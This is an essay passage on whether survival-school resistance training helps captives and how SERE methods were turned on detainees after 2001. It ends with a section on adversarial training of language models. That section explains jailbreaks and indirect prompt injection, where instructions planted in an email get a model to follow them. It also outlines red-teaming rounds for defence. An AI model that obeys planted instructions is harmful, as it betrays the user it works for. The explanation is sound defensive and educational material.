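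Researchers could also compare Air Force men who trained before the 1964 directive with those who trained after it, and do the same for the Navy, whose hard line stayed in place until the late 1960s. If the later Air Force group did worse and the later Navy group did not, the loss of fallback teaching might explain it. The Navy comparison would help to account for changes that affected everyone, such as harsher interrogators. Both comparisons would require each man's training record and debriefing, which the anonymous survey could not supply.

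### Later captures

Sweden's survival school also trains journalists who are likely to work in war zones. Two of them, the reporter Magnus Falkehed and the photographer Niclas Hammarström, spent six weeks as hostages after armed men abducted them in Syria in November 2013. In Naharnet's *Military Training Helped Swedish Journalists Survive Syria Abduction*, Falkehed thanks the school and says that without it "we wouldn't have survived more than ten minutes". The two men said they were less anxious because they had known what was going to happen at every stage.

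SBS's *Freed Swedish journalists back in Sweden* reports that the two men's captors beat them regularly and staged mock executions, and that the pair said they had done their utmost to win their captors' respect. Wisén and colleagues quote a journalist captured in Syria in 2013, probably one of these two, who took comfort from recognising situations he had met in training. They rightly call this kind of evidence anecdotal.

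The case supports the idea that familiarity can calm a captive, and the account is more useful because the men spoke on the day they returned rather than years later. But they described only their composure. They were not soldiers with military secrets, and the reports do not mention any demand for propaganda. Nobody can check what would have happened in the first ten minutes without the course. Only survivors can give such accounts, so any trained journalists who were killed by their captors are missing from the evidence.

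Iran has also captured Western sailors, for much shorter periods. In 2007 it held 15 British sailors and marines for 13 days, and its television channels showed some of them admitting that they had entered Iranian waters. In 2016 it held ten American sailors overnight and broadcast a video of one of them apologising. Both cases show that a captor can obtain useful footage without months of imprisonment. We can't learn anything about training from them without knowing what each captive had been taught and how similar people without that training behaved under the same pressure.

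### A study that could settle the question

The most direct approach would be to assign people to training at random and compare those whom an enemy later captured. Randomisation would deal with most of the problems in the Vietnam survey, because pilots with more education or better nerves would be about equally likely to end up in either group. The study would need four parts:

1. Before deployment, researchers randomly assign people to a course and record exactly what each person learned and practised.
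2. They keep track of everyone who falls into enemy hands, including those who die there.
3. After release, interviewers who do not know how each person trained ask everyone the same questions. They check the answers against fellow prisoners' accounts, the captor's broadcasts and any prison records that become available.
4. They score information, propaganda, composure and later mental health separately.

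The main practical obstacle to a randomised trial is that capture is rare. Suppose that 26 percent of the comparison group would produce propaganda and that a good course would halve this to 13 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect, the study would need about 140 captives in each group. Vietnam War 50th reports that roughly 2.59 million Americans served in Southeast Asia, so about one in 3,800 returned from captivity. At that rate, researchers would have to randomise more than a million people. They would need far fewer if they studied only combat aircrew, who ran a much higher risk of capture, but getting an answer might still take a long war. People captured together also influence one another, which would increase the required number.

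It would be hard to justify sending a fighter pilot into combat without resistance training just to serve as a comparison. A school could instead assign each trainee to one of two versions of its course, for instance one where the questioner quietly guides trainees to success and one where he gives no help. That would show which version works better, but not whether either works better than no training.

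The US Army might also be able to test that by offering the unfilled places at its SERE school (about 600 a year in 2022) to randomly chosen infantry units. No one would lose a place, and the units not chosen would form a fair comparison group.

Since few if any of these soldiers would ever become prisoners, the study would need a substitute for capture, such as a mock interrogation a year later by skilled outsiders who did not know which soldiers had been trained. A surprise test would be more realistic, but soldiers would have to agree to the possibility in advance, and they may find it hard to refuse their own commanders. The interrogators could not use torture, so the result would apply mainly to questioning without it, and 73 percent of the respondents had faced worse than that in Vietnam.

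Researchers would also need frank answers from real captives, which are hard to get if an honest answer might lead to a court-martial. The Pentagon removed most of that fear after Vietnam by declining to prosecute. Promising immunity before a war would be harder, because it might weaken the obligation to resist. Publishing the results could also help captors. A note in the Vietnam questionnaire asked respondents to consider whether a captor would quickly learn any official lower limit on what prisoners could say, and a published study of when trained prisoners usually give way would provide much the same information.

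The United States debriefed every prisoner who returned in 1973, and the survival schools knew what they had taught. Armed forces could still keep a confidential file on each trainee's course and performance, and link it to a standard debriefing if the trainee returns from captivity. They could then at least find out whether people who did well in mock captivity also did well in real captivity.

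## Other explanations for why some prisoners hold out

Even complete records on every prisoner would leave some doubt about whether training helped them hold out. A pilot who has gone through mock captivity has usually also passed a demanding selection process, and he may believe in the war and have comrades in the next cell. Any of these could explain why he holds out. The closest thing to a comparison between prepared and unprepared captives comes from civilians in Turkey.

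### Survivors of torture in Turkey

*Psychological preparedness for trauma as a protective factor in survivors of torture* (Başoğlu et al., 1997) reports interviews with 89 torture survivors, 55 of whom were political activists. The other 34 had never been politically active, had no commitment to a cause or group, and had not expected arrest or torture. The activists had suffered more severe torture, but the non-activists had more psychological problems. Less prepared survivors also remembered more distress during the torture itself.

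The activists were tortured more severely but were not worse off, so severity alone does not explain how people fared. But the effect of preparedness was modest, explaining 9 percent of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 4 percent of the variation in general psychological problems (correlations of about 0.3 and 0.2).

Preparedness in this study combined several things. A typical activist knew what happened to prisoners, expected to be arrested, was committed to a cause and had often been through rough treatment before. A survival school can teach the knowledge and create some of the expectation, and mock captivity imitates the earlier exposure, but a two-week course can do little about commitment. Başoğlu and colleagues think their results support the ideas that earlier stress immunizes people and that stress does more harm when people can't predict or control it. They may be right, but the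 activists had all of these things at once, so the comparison can't show which one protected them. If it was mostly commitment, the study offers very little support for rehearsal.

The activists may also have had more support from comrades afterwards. Since the researchers asked about preparedness long after the event, people who were still suffering may have remembered themselves as less prepared than they were.

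The study's biggest limitation for resistance training is that it measured distress, not what people told their interrogators. An activist who named all his friends on the first day would count as a success if he had little distress afterward.

An earlier study by Başoğlu's group, *Psychological effects of torture* (1994), compared 55 tortured activists in Istanbul, apparently the same people, with 55 closely matched activists who had not been tortured. The survivors reported an average of 291 exposures to 23 forms of torture and had spent an average of 47 months in prison. They had more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety and depression than the comparison group, but their PTSD was only moderately severe and their general mood was normal. The researchers suggested that preparedness, commitment, repeated exposure and social support had protected them. This was a reasonable guess, but the study could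 not test it because both groups were activists and the comparison measured only the effect of torture.

A later Turkish thesis, *İşkence travmasının nesnel ve öznel şiddetinin ve travmaya hazırlıklı olma derecesinin travma*, found a similar pattern to the 1997 study. It covered 101 people who had experienced an average of 29 torture stressors in detention or prison, and about 27 percent of them probably had PTSD. The strongest predictors of PTSD were distress during torture and low preparedness. The activists had again faced more kinds of torture but had fewer symptoms. They also reported more control over what was happening, and people who had felt little control were more likely to be depressed. This fits the American instructors' worry about learned helplessness, though survivors also have to judge from memory how much control they felt.

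The pattern also appears outside Turkey. *Refugee Trauma Versus Torture Trauma* (1998), a study of Tibetan refugees, linked better mental health among former prisoners to political commitment, support in exile and prior knowledge of imprisonment and torture. Together these factors seem to protect people's health, but nobody has separated their effects.

### Belief in the cause

McCain, in *The Code of Conduct and the Vietnam Prisoners of War*, writes that a strong belief in his country's foreign policy is the biggest factor in whether a man performs creditably as a prisoner. He noticed a difference in attitude between men captured from 1965 to 1968 and those captured in the last stages of the war, after the anti-war movement had grown. In his view, the few prisoners who doubted that the war was legal or that the Code of Conduct was valid were very easy targets for propaganda. He wanted the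 armed forces to explain foreign policy to everyone they might send to fight, starting in basic training.

The difference between early and late prisoners could also come from the milder treatment after 1969, which gave later arrivals less reason to hate their captors. McCain writes that humiliations such as compulsory bowing strengthened prisoners' resistance. Many former prisoners told him or others that if North Vietnam had kept to the Geneva Convention, it might have sent home men who were grateful and even sympathetic. Vrij, Morgan and Kleinman also argue in *Psychological Perspectives on Interrogation* that harsh interrogation is likely to increase resistance, so harsh treatment may have caused some of the defiance in Hanoi.

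Kane makes the strongest claim for conviction in *Exploring Resistance Training with Terrorists*, an opinion essay about captured terrorist leaders. Kane argues that ideology decides who resists, and that resistance training tests an ability without creating it. According to Kane, many American interrogators thought these detainees had received only minimal training, too long ago to be of much use, yet the detainees resisted better than most conventional prisoners. That would be a striking example of resistance with little training, but Kane gives no figures. The process of selection by which people rise to lead a terrorist organisation may also explain some of their resistance. A detainee can also give away information, such as an address, without abandoning his ideology.

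James Stockdale, the highest-ranking naval officer among the Vietnam prisoners, doubted that political instruction would prepare men to resist. In *Experiences as a POW in Vietnam*, a lecture from about a year after his release, he recommended a broad liberal education instead. He thought it would teach an officer that people have always had roles to play, and that he could play his without settling every question about a war. On this view, a prisoner can resist because it is his job, even if he has doubts about the war. That would help the armed forces, since they can't expect everyone to agree with the next war.

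### Contact and leadership

McCain calls belief the biggest factor, but elsewhere in the same paper he says the two keys to resistance are communication and leadership. His evidence for these is more concrete. In a part of the Hanoi prison that the Americans called Little Vegas, about 15 men in one building communicated from dawn until dusk. Their morale was high and they performed outstandingly. Another group no more than ten feet away did not keep up communications, and McCain judged their morale and performance unsatisfactory.

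Survival school is unlikely to explain this difference, because nearly all the American airmen in Hanoi had attended one. But McCain does not say how the men came to be in each building. The guards may have grouped together prisoners who had already given in, or one energetic officer may have kept the men tapping and kept their morale up. Men who were ashamed of what they had signed may also have stopped answering. McCain reports a similar pattern across whole camps, where resistance was poor if prisoners received little guidance and strong if they had forceful leaders. The prisoners' resistance may also have helped their leaders, since men who are still willing to resist are easier to lead.

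It is at least clear how contact could help. Interrogators told each new prisoner that everyone else in the camp was cooperating, and played him tapes to prove it. By tapping on the wall to other prisoners, a man could find out that this was false, or that the speaker had made the tape under torture. Contact also let senior officers issue rules that adapted the Code to conditions in Hanoi, which the prisoners called "plums". Stockdale says he and the other leaders set a standard they thought every man could meet, and ruled that nobody would fall short of it without significant torture. Each prisoner's comrades would usually know whether he had met it.

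McCain says contact kept men sane through as much as four and a half years of solitary confinement. Civilian evidence weakly supports this. In *Burmese political dissidents in Thailand* (1996), a survey of young exiles, 38 percent reported torture. Those who had relied on camaraderie or on *weria*, a Buddhist idea of self-confidence, had somewhat fewer symptoms of depression and PTSD.

### Temperament and selection

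The men who held out may have had personal traits that would have led them to do so anywhere. Most studies of this possibility look at mental health after release. The longest, *Optimism Predicts Resilience in Repatriated Prisoners of War* (Segovia, Moore and colleagues, 2012), used the records of 440 former Vietnam prisoners. It defined resilience as having received no psychiatric diagnosis in the 37 years since 1973, and more than half of the men met that definition.

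Optimism was the best single predictor of resilience, accounting for 17 percent of the variation, against 1 percent for time in solitary confinement. The odds of being resilient were about five times as high for the most optimistic third of the men as for the least optimistic. When the researchers combined six predictors, which they could do for only 224 men, optimism and greater age at capture were the only two that clearly still mattered.

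But the men took the personality test behind the optimism scores in about 1975, two years after most of them came home, and nobody had measured their optimism before capture. A man may have been optimistic because he was recovering well. The test was also designed partly to detect psychiatric problems, which could have affected the optimism scores. The researchers checked for this and found that the number of abnormal scores on the test did not predict later illness once they allowed for optimism. That helps, but it can't show what the men were like before captivity. Captivity may even change how people see themselves. The 30 former prisoners in *Posttraumatic growth in former Vietnam prisoners of war* (2008) reported moderate personal growth, and some of the statements they agreed with most strongly were about personal strength.

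Stockdale had a much lower opinion of optimists. *Psychosocial facets of resilience*, a review, quotes his answer when someone asked who had not made it out of Vietnam. He named the optimists, the ones who had said, "We're going to be out by Christmas". Segovia and colleagues define optimism differently, as a habit of seeing bad events as temporary, limited and not one's own fault, but expecting to be home by Christmas surely fits the first part of that definition. Stockdale and the study could still both be right, because the study includes only men who came home and would therefore miss any optimists whom disappointment helped to kill.

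Age and education at capture are better evidence of what the men were like before captivity, since captivity can't have changed either. *Positive Adjustment Among American Repatriated Prisoners of the Vietnam War*, a study of 567 men, found that age, education and physical torture were all related to mental distress on return. That distress predicted poorer adjustment three decades later.

Segovia and colleagues also found that 64 percent of officers were resilient, compared with 23 percent of enlisted men. They regard rank largely as a stand-in for education, but it could also reflect training or where a man was held, since many enlisted soldiers were held in the south. Older men had usually served longer, too, and may have taken more courses. Segovia and colleagues suggest that strict screening and training together might explain why solitary confinement did less lasting damage than expected,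 but they call this speculative and did not test it.

Selection therefore probably explains part of the Vietnam prisoners' good record, at least on health. McCain warned against rewriting the Code on the basis of Vietnam alone, because the average infantryman would find it much harder than a well-educated pilot to invent a cover story and judge what he could safely say.

### Case studies or compounds

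McCain still thought that instruction in the Code was largely responsible for the prisoners' good record, although he could not separate its effect from the other causes he describes. He objected to the mock prison compound because the schools could never make it realistic. He wanted them to spend the time instead on films, lectures and case studies that showed the whole prison experience, including its failures and the need to forgive them.

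A case study can cover pressures that take years to build up. McCain describes how North Vietnam released twelve prisoners early, in groups of three. The releases led a few of the men left behind to cooperate more than they otherwise would have, in the hope of being next. Small favours worked in a similar way. Guards gave some prisoners drawing materials, and many of the pictures ended up in exhibitions in Hanoi or Paris. An instructor can stage an offer of early release, but he can't make it as tempting as it would be after four years in captivity.

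Real cases also include successful fallback resistance. After weeks of severe treatment, one prisoner agreed to confess to crimes against the Vietnamese people and named the fictional characters Clark Kent and Ben Casey among his fellow airmen. An audience in Stockholm laughed when the confession was read aloud. His captors punished him severely but never again forced him to write a statement.

The best argument for realistic rehearsal comes from Stockdale, who came home with great respect for the part of survival school that McCain wanted to cut. It had given him practice in taking physical abuse and mental harassment, and he thought people needed both. "You have to practice being hazed," he told his audience. He valued contact sports and his "plebe year" at the US Naval Academy, when older students harass newcomers, for the same reason. A fellow prisoner named Shumaker, quoted in the U.S.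 Naval Academy Alumni Association's *Operation Homecoming*, also credits a tough plebe year, which taught him to stay fit and alert.

McCain's paper supports Stockdale more than McCain seems to have noticed. He writes that the fear of punishment was often worse than the punishment, and that men who had played contact sports withstood torture better. He also says that guards made prisoners kneel or stand for hours. The prisoners learned from experience to obey at first and then, once the pain was extreme but not yet damaging, gradually to refuse, so that the guards had to do the punishing themselves. A lecturer could explain this in a minute, but judging the right moment while in pain is harder. The 1996 meta-analysis of stress inoculation found that acting out a stressful situation improved performance more than imagining it.

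A training compound can also rehearse leadership and contact between prisoners, which McCain considered decisive. The American exercise of 2002 did this by isolating trainees and testing whether they replaced a lost leader. Leadership and contact are alternatives to rehearsal as explanations only if the exercise leaves them out.

Even so, Stockdale's examples are very different from a few days in a mock prison. Plebe year lasts most of a year, and young men who choose a military academy or a contact sport may be tougher to begin with. Mock prisons seem sensible for preparing people for the first interrogations, and case studies for the months that follow, but this is a judgement, as nobody appears to have compared the two methods.

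### Experiments on withholding information

Laboratory researchers have studied how to get information out of people far more often than how to help people withhold it. In a typical experiment, described in *Effectiveness of Army Field Manual Interrogation Approaches*, Duke, Wood and colleagues induced half of 120 participants to cheat on a test, then accused and interrogated all of them. The cheaters had a reason to hide what they had done, but the researchers varied the interrogator's approach and prepared nobody to resist it.

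Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, came closer. They also had 120 participants, who played sources with information to reveal or withhold. The researchers told half of them to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew, and to offer things he seemed to know. An interviewer then either asked direct questions or used the Scharff technique. This technique, named after a German interrogator of the Second World War, works by influencing how much the source thinks the interviewer knows.

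The advice did not work. Informed sources gave an average of 1.62 pieces of information that the interviewer already had, and uninformed sources gave 1.65. Informed sources who faced the Scharff technique tried more counter-strategies, but with no obvious benefit. A prisoner who overestimates what his captor knows could make the same mistake with much worse consequences. However, the participants had only heard about the strategy, not practised it, and Rantamäki and colleagues recommend testing fuller training.

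One advantage of research on fraud is that the targets don't know they are in an experiment. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students phoned 48 university researchers, told them their computers were sending out spam, and asked them to download a program to fix it. Some of the researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed warning.

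| Preparation | People phoned | Did what the caller asked |
|---|---|---|
| None that they remembered | 26 | 46% |
| Leaflet one week earlier | 11 | 9% |
| Leaflet two weeks earlier | 11 | 55% |

With groups of 11, the difference between one week and two is five people. The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unprepared, which may have made the leaflet look more effective at one week than it was. If the protection does fade that fast, a briefing given years before capture would probably help very little.

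Other results with warnings are mixed. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, the same group had earlier sent 31 people to ask 118 employees for their office keys. A leaflet and a reminder made the employees less likely to hand them over. But *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks* (Junger, Montoya and Overink, 2017) found that warning Dutch shoppers not to disclose personal information made no difference, and may have led them to disclose more. In that sample, 79 percent gave an email address and 44 percent gave part of a bank account number. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on End-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled many studies and concluded that training improves what people know more than what they do in the long run.

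None of these experiments isolates the effect of rehearsal. They tested information and warnings, which are closer to McCain's lectures than to Stockdale's hazing, and the participants had little to fear from the questioner. The mixed results give reason to doubt that lectures alone would be enough, but they are not evidence that a mock prison would work better.

A survival school could test McCain's proposal by randomly assigning half of each class to the compound and the other half to films and case studies for the same number of hours. Outside interrogators would then question everyone, and the trainees who had watched films could go through the compound afterwards. If the trainees from the compound gave away less, conviction and temperament would be unlikely to explain the difference.

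## Injury, abuse and the misuse of training methods

A school that compared the compound with films and case studies would also need to record which of them harmed more people. A trainee may break a bone, develop lasting psychological symptoms, or be abused by an instructor. After 2001 the training also led to harm outside the schools, when American officials used methods from it on detainees.

### Injuries and withdrawals

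Ben Sherwood, who interviewed former prisoners for a book about survival, writes in HuffPost that American trainees have suffered broken bones and eardrums, but he gives no numbers.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), a Justice Department memorandum about a CIA prisoner, gives more exact figures for psychological problems at the Air Force school. Of the 26,829 people trained from 1992 through 2001, 4.3 percent had contact with the school's psychologists, and the school withdrew 3.2 percent of that group for psychological reasons. That is about 37 people, or 0.14 percent of all trainees.

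Jerald Ogrisseg, the school's psychologist from 1999 to 2002, gave a Senate hearing almost the same percentages, but for roughly 14,000 students. His testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2009), described the 4.3 percent as having had adverse psychological reactions. Such different totals are unlikely to produce the same percentages, so one of the totals may be wrong. With either total, fewer than two trainees in 1,000 left for psychological reasons.

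Ogrisseg concluded that lasting harm was probably minimal. Students had three debriefings, two of them with the psychology staff, who told them their reactions were normal. Very few students complained afterwards. His data also showed that students finished more confident that they could follow the Code of Conduct.

But a low withdrawal rate mainly shows that people finished the course. The psychologists persuaded nearly 97 percent of the distressed students to continue, and someone who finishes after counselling may still have nightmares a year later. Ogrisseg acknowledged that the school did not routinely survey students in later years. If 1 percent of the 26,829 students had developed lasting symptoms, the withdrawal figures might not include any of those 268 people.

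The lack of complaints is not much more reassuring, since aircrew may keep quiet about symptoms that could end their flying careers. One man who had trained more than 20 years earlier did write to ask about long-term effects. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum, a school official found it impossible to attribute the man's symptoms to the training. Without any follow-up, it would have been just as hard to rule out the training as a cause.

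Another official told the CIA that he had trained 10,000 students in three and a half years, and that only two had dropped out after instructors used physical techniques on them. That is a seventh of the Air Force's withdrawal rate, though the two counts probably measure different things. He knew of two congressional inquiries in seven years, one about a temporary injury that a trainee had suffered in a confinement box and the other about claims, which he dismissed, that the course had driven two people to commit crimes.

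These figures support the schools' case that screened trainees rarely break down badly enough to have to leave the course. They provide very little evidence about symptoms that appear or persist after the course.

### When exposure sensitises

Stress inoculation assumes that each exposure leaves a person better able to handle the next one. But exposure can also cause sensitisation, a stronger reaction to the same stress later. A trainee who copes with a shouting interrogator may later associate shouting with a technique that worked, while one who is overwhelmed may associate it with panic and giving in, and may panic sooner the next time.

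The Navy used waterboarding, a form of mock drowning, in training until November 2007. Ogrisseg, who had watched the Navy use it, testified that it made trainees comply with the instructors every time. In debriefings, trainees said that if anyone brought them near the board again, they would probably do whatever that person demanded. Ogrisseg considered this incompatible with stress inoculation and closer to teaching learned helplessness.

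His evidence is limited because the trainees were predicting how they would behave, and nobody put them through the exercise again to check. But they had passed medical screening, had doctors standing by and knew they were on a course. If an exercise can teach people to surrender even under those conditions, a school can't assume that its safeguards will make every frightening experience useful.

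Control seems to be a large part of the difference. KPBS's *Psychologists Dispute Claim In Interrogation Memos* (2009), an NPR report, refers to dozens of studies in which people who felt they had no control during a trauma were more likely to suffer lasting harm, such as PTSD or depression. This is a problem for the schools, because captivity consists largely of losing control. *Pre-Academic Laboratory (PREAL) Operating Instructions* tells guards to keep trainees dependent on them to build up "the psychological stress of helplessness", but it also tells interrogators to prevent learned helplessness.

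The two instructions are compatible if the trainee first feels helpless and then finds something that works. Sherwood writes that instructors on the Air Force course push everyone to the point of giving up, then show them that they can keep going. The danger is that a trainee learns only to feel helpless, and an instructor may not notice.

A school could test for sensitisation by randomly choosing some trainees to take the course a few months later than the rest. Before the second group started, everyone would face the same mild interrogation. If people who had coped badly on the course now did worse than similar people who had not yet taken it, the course had probably sensitised them.

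### Instructors who go too far

Ogrisseg told the Senate that preventing "behavioral drift" was part of his job. Instructors who play a cruel captor for long enough may gradually exceed what the role requires, or stop feeling responsible for what they do to trainees. Psychologists therefore screened instructors, taught supervisors the warning signs and reviewed every adverse incident immediately. Ogrisseg also chaired a panel with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States that developed a programme for selecting instructors.

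These precautions show that the schools take the risk seriously, but not how often instructors abuse trainees. Complaints are a poor guide to that, because a trainee who expects instructors to insult and frighten him can't easily tell when one of them has broken the rules. The official whom the Office of Legal Counsel cited on lasting effects knew of one complaint to an inspector general while the school trained 10,000 people, and it did not concern psychological harm.

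The rules themselves permitted humiliating treatment. The 2002 handbook forbade instructors to march hooded trainees in circles or jerk them about for amusement, but it also prescribed an intimate body search in front of an observer of the opposite sex, and humiliation was one of its stated aims. A trainee who found this search traumatic could not have reported it as a breach of the rules.

### From the schools to the detainees

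The Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, the Department of Defense body that oversees SERE training, had spent decades studying how captors treated Americans. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) describes how other parts of the government came to use that knowledge. The committee, whose members included McCain, reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 70 people. Levin (2009) told the Senate in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* that the Department of Defense reviewed the report before the committee released a declassified version.

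The main decisions were these:

- **December 2001:** The office of the Department of Defense's general counsel, William Haynes, asked the training agency for information about exploiting detainees. The committee knew of no earlier request like it.
- **February 2002:** President George W. Bush determined that the Third Geneva Convention did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and that Taliban detainees were not entitled to prisoner-of-war status.
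- **July 2002:** Haynes's deputy asked for methods that had worked against Americans. He later confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse-engineer" them. The agency sent a list.
- **August 2002:** The Justice Department approved the methods that the CIA proposed to use on a prisoner.
- **September and October 2002:** Instructors from the agency trained staff from the US detention camp at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. The camp's commander then requested permission to use similar methods.
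- **November 2002:** All four armed services raised legal concerns or called for further review. The legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a review, but she testified that the chairman told her to stop because Haynes wanted it ended. Neither man remembered this.
- **December 2002:** Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 15 of the 18 methods. Two instructors from a Navy survival school went to Guantánamo and demonstrated some of their techniques.
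- **January 2003:** Rumsfeld withdrew his approval after the Navy's general counsel threatened to put his objections on record. By then, interrogators in Afghanistan had learned of the methods, which later spread to Iraq.
- **September 2003:** The training agency sent a team to Iraq with permission to use SERE methods on detainees. One member, Colonel Steven Kleinman, intervened to stop abusive interrogations.
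- **September 2004:** The agency's parent command ruled that helping with interrogations lay outside its role.

The committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval was a direct cause of abuse at Guantánamo and that the training agency's support had contributed to abuse.

The agency had included a warning with its July 2002 list that physical or psychological duress could strengthen a prisoner's determination to resist, produce unreliable answers and encourage other countries to torture captured Americans. But the list left out some of the schools' safety limits. The Navy's instructions for waterboarding allowed no more than two pints of water, whereas the list allowed up to a gallon and a half, six times as much. The list also replaced a 20-second limit with "a short period of time".

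There was also little reason to expect the methods to produce good intelligence. Most survival instructors have no training in questioning real prisoners, and some of the methods imitated those that Chinese captors had used in Korea to obtain false confessions. The Navy instructors who visited Guantánamo left behind a chart of these methods as teaching material for interrogators. It bore the name of Biderman, the sociologist who had defended the Korea prisoners' record, and drew on research that had helped explain why prisoners confessed falsely.

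The formal prohibition came in stages. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Field Verification* (2010), a review by the same office in August 2006 criticised the spread of training techniques into operations without proper oversight. A new Army interrogation manual, issued that September, authorised no SERE techniques. In October 2008 the department issued a directive banning their use on anyone in its custody or control, and in June 2009 the training agency's parent command reminded the services of the ban.

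Inspectors then visited six survival schools and the training agency's own academy. All of them now told students at the end of the course that they were not qualified to interrogate detainees, and explained the possible penalties under military law. The inspectors found that the permanent rules for overseeing the schools did not yet include the ban, and the responsible office agreed to add it to a forthcoming instruction. The visits confirmed what the schools taught, but it is harder to check whether anyone would refuse a request like the one in 2002.

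### Why the trainees' safety proved nothing about the detainees

In August 2002, Jay Bybee, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memorandum on ten techniques that the CIA wanted to use on Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda member. US law defines severe mental suffering partly by whether it causes "prolonged mental harm", so the lawyers needed evidence about lasting effects. Military schools had used all but one of the techniques on trainees and reported no prolonged harm, so Bybee concluded that Zubaydah was unlikely to suffer it either.

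The evidence about trainees was weak because the Air Force did not survey them afterwards. Its figures also did not cover waterboarding, which its school prohibited. Waterboarding raised the most serious legal questions, and the memorandum's evidence on it came from the recollections of people familiar with the Navy's training.

Even good evidence about trainees would not have justified the conclusion. Schools screen out people with medical or psychological problems, so a low rate of harm among the rest doesn't predict the effect on someone who would have failed the screening. Trainees consent to the exercise, know roughly when it will end and have a phrase for stopping it. They can see even a frightening session as a lesson run by people on their own side who want them to succeed. A detainee has none of these reassurances and may arrive injured, as Zubaydah did.

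Ogrisseg gave the committee a similar list of differences. His assessment of the training's effects had reached Haynes's office along with the list of techniques, but he said he had written it about students and would not stand by its conclusions for detainees. Gary Hazlett, who had worked with Morgan on the study of trainees' memories of their interrogators, told NPR that trainees, unlike detainees, can stop the process at any time.

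The length of sleep deprivation also differed. According to the memorandum, military training kept people awake for up to 48 hours. The CIA's plan allowed up to 11 days. Even if 48 hours had harmed no one, that would not have shown that 11 days was safe.

The lawyers had considered the risks to Zubaydah. A psychological assessment described him as resilient, and medical staff were to watch the interrogations and stop them if necessary. These measures imitated the schools' screening and supervision, but they gave him no control. Trainees could end the pressure by saying a phrase, which was one of their main protections. The plan depended on denying Zubaydah that control. Interrogators wanted to convince him that he could influence his surroundings only by cooperating, so he would have to give information to end the pressure.

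People tortured in custody would have been a better comparison. The memorandum reports that the CIA had found no empirical data on the effects of the techniques, except for work on sleep deprivation. But eight years earlier, Başoğlu's group had linked torture to psychological symptoms in Turkish activists. Although that study did not isolate the CIA's techniques, it examined prisoners whose captors meant them harm.

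McCain's objection to mock captivity also applies here. If an exercise differs too much from captivity to show how a prisoner would resist, it cannot show how captivity would affect him either.

The Justice Department eventually conceded much of this. Its Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (2005) that trainees were "in a very different situation" from detainees, but it kept referring to the trainees' experience and upheld its earlier conclusion. The CIA's own medical office had also objected that waterboarding in training was very different from the agency's use of it, according to an inspector general's report quoted in emptywheel's *The Bybee Memo Can't Be Used for Good Faith Defense on Water-Boarding* (2009). The Knight Institute's archive entry for the 2002 memorandum, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative*, describes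 it as rescinded.

### A store of attack knowledge

A school can't rehearse an attack without knowing how attackers carry it out. The survival schools learned how by debriefing returned prisoners, and over five decades they collected the methods that had worked best on Americans. Any library of simulated attacks can also help someone carry out real ones, because it shows which methods work and may come with people who have practised them hundreds of times.

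In July 2002, after teaching another agency's staff for two days, an instructor named Joseph Witsch wrote that America's enemies had had limited success with these methods, partly because they applied them badly. He thought his agency could "refine the process". He and his colleagues looked like experts in real interrogations because they knew how to simulate enemy ones, but they had also taught waterboarding, which none of them had carried out.

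The schools' secrecy did not prevent this, because the requests came from officials of their own government. Staff who left also took their knowledge with them. Psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen formed a company with other former officials of the training agency, where Jessen had been the senior SERE psychologist. By July 2007 the company had between 55 and 60 employees, and six of its seven owners had worked for the agency or one of the survival schools.

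A school needs its library of methods to prepare personnel for capture, but it can decide in advance who may use the material and for what, and keep the safety limits attached to every description of a method. The training agency had no such rule in July 2002. Its chief of staff, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Baumgartner, suspected that Haynes's office wanted the techniques for interrogations, and he warned that using them on detainees would need the administration's approval. But he wanted to be helpful, and his superiors gave him permission to send the list.

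## How AI models are trained against simulated attacks

AI developers also attack their own systems to make them more resistant to attacks by others. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or other material that the model will read while working for someone else, and the model follows them.

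Adversarial training means training a model on inputs built to make it fail. A round usually goes like this:

1. Developers, or a program they have built, produce a large number of attacks on the current model.
2. They run the attacks and keep the ones that succeed. A grader, usually another model, decides which did.
3. For each successful attack they produce the answer the model should have given. That might be a refusal, or a summary of the email that ignores the planted instruction.
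4. They adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the wanted answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
5. They build new attacks against the updated model and start again.

Some methods skip step 3 and instead reward the model for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Developers can also skip step 5, but then they learn only how the model does against attacks it has already been trained on.

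### The worst allowed attack

Researchers first worked the method out for image classifiers, programs that label photographs. Changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treated defence as a single optimisation problem, usually written like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

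Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer. The model's weights are θ, the attacker's change to the input is δ, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The loss, L, is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The inner max finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input. The outer min finds the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over all the inputs, as small as possible.

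Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph of a dog, and the worst allowed change to the photograph raises the loss to 2.3. Adversarial training adjusts the model to reduce the loss of 2.3, whereas ordinary training would make little correction because it uses the loss of 0.1.

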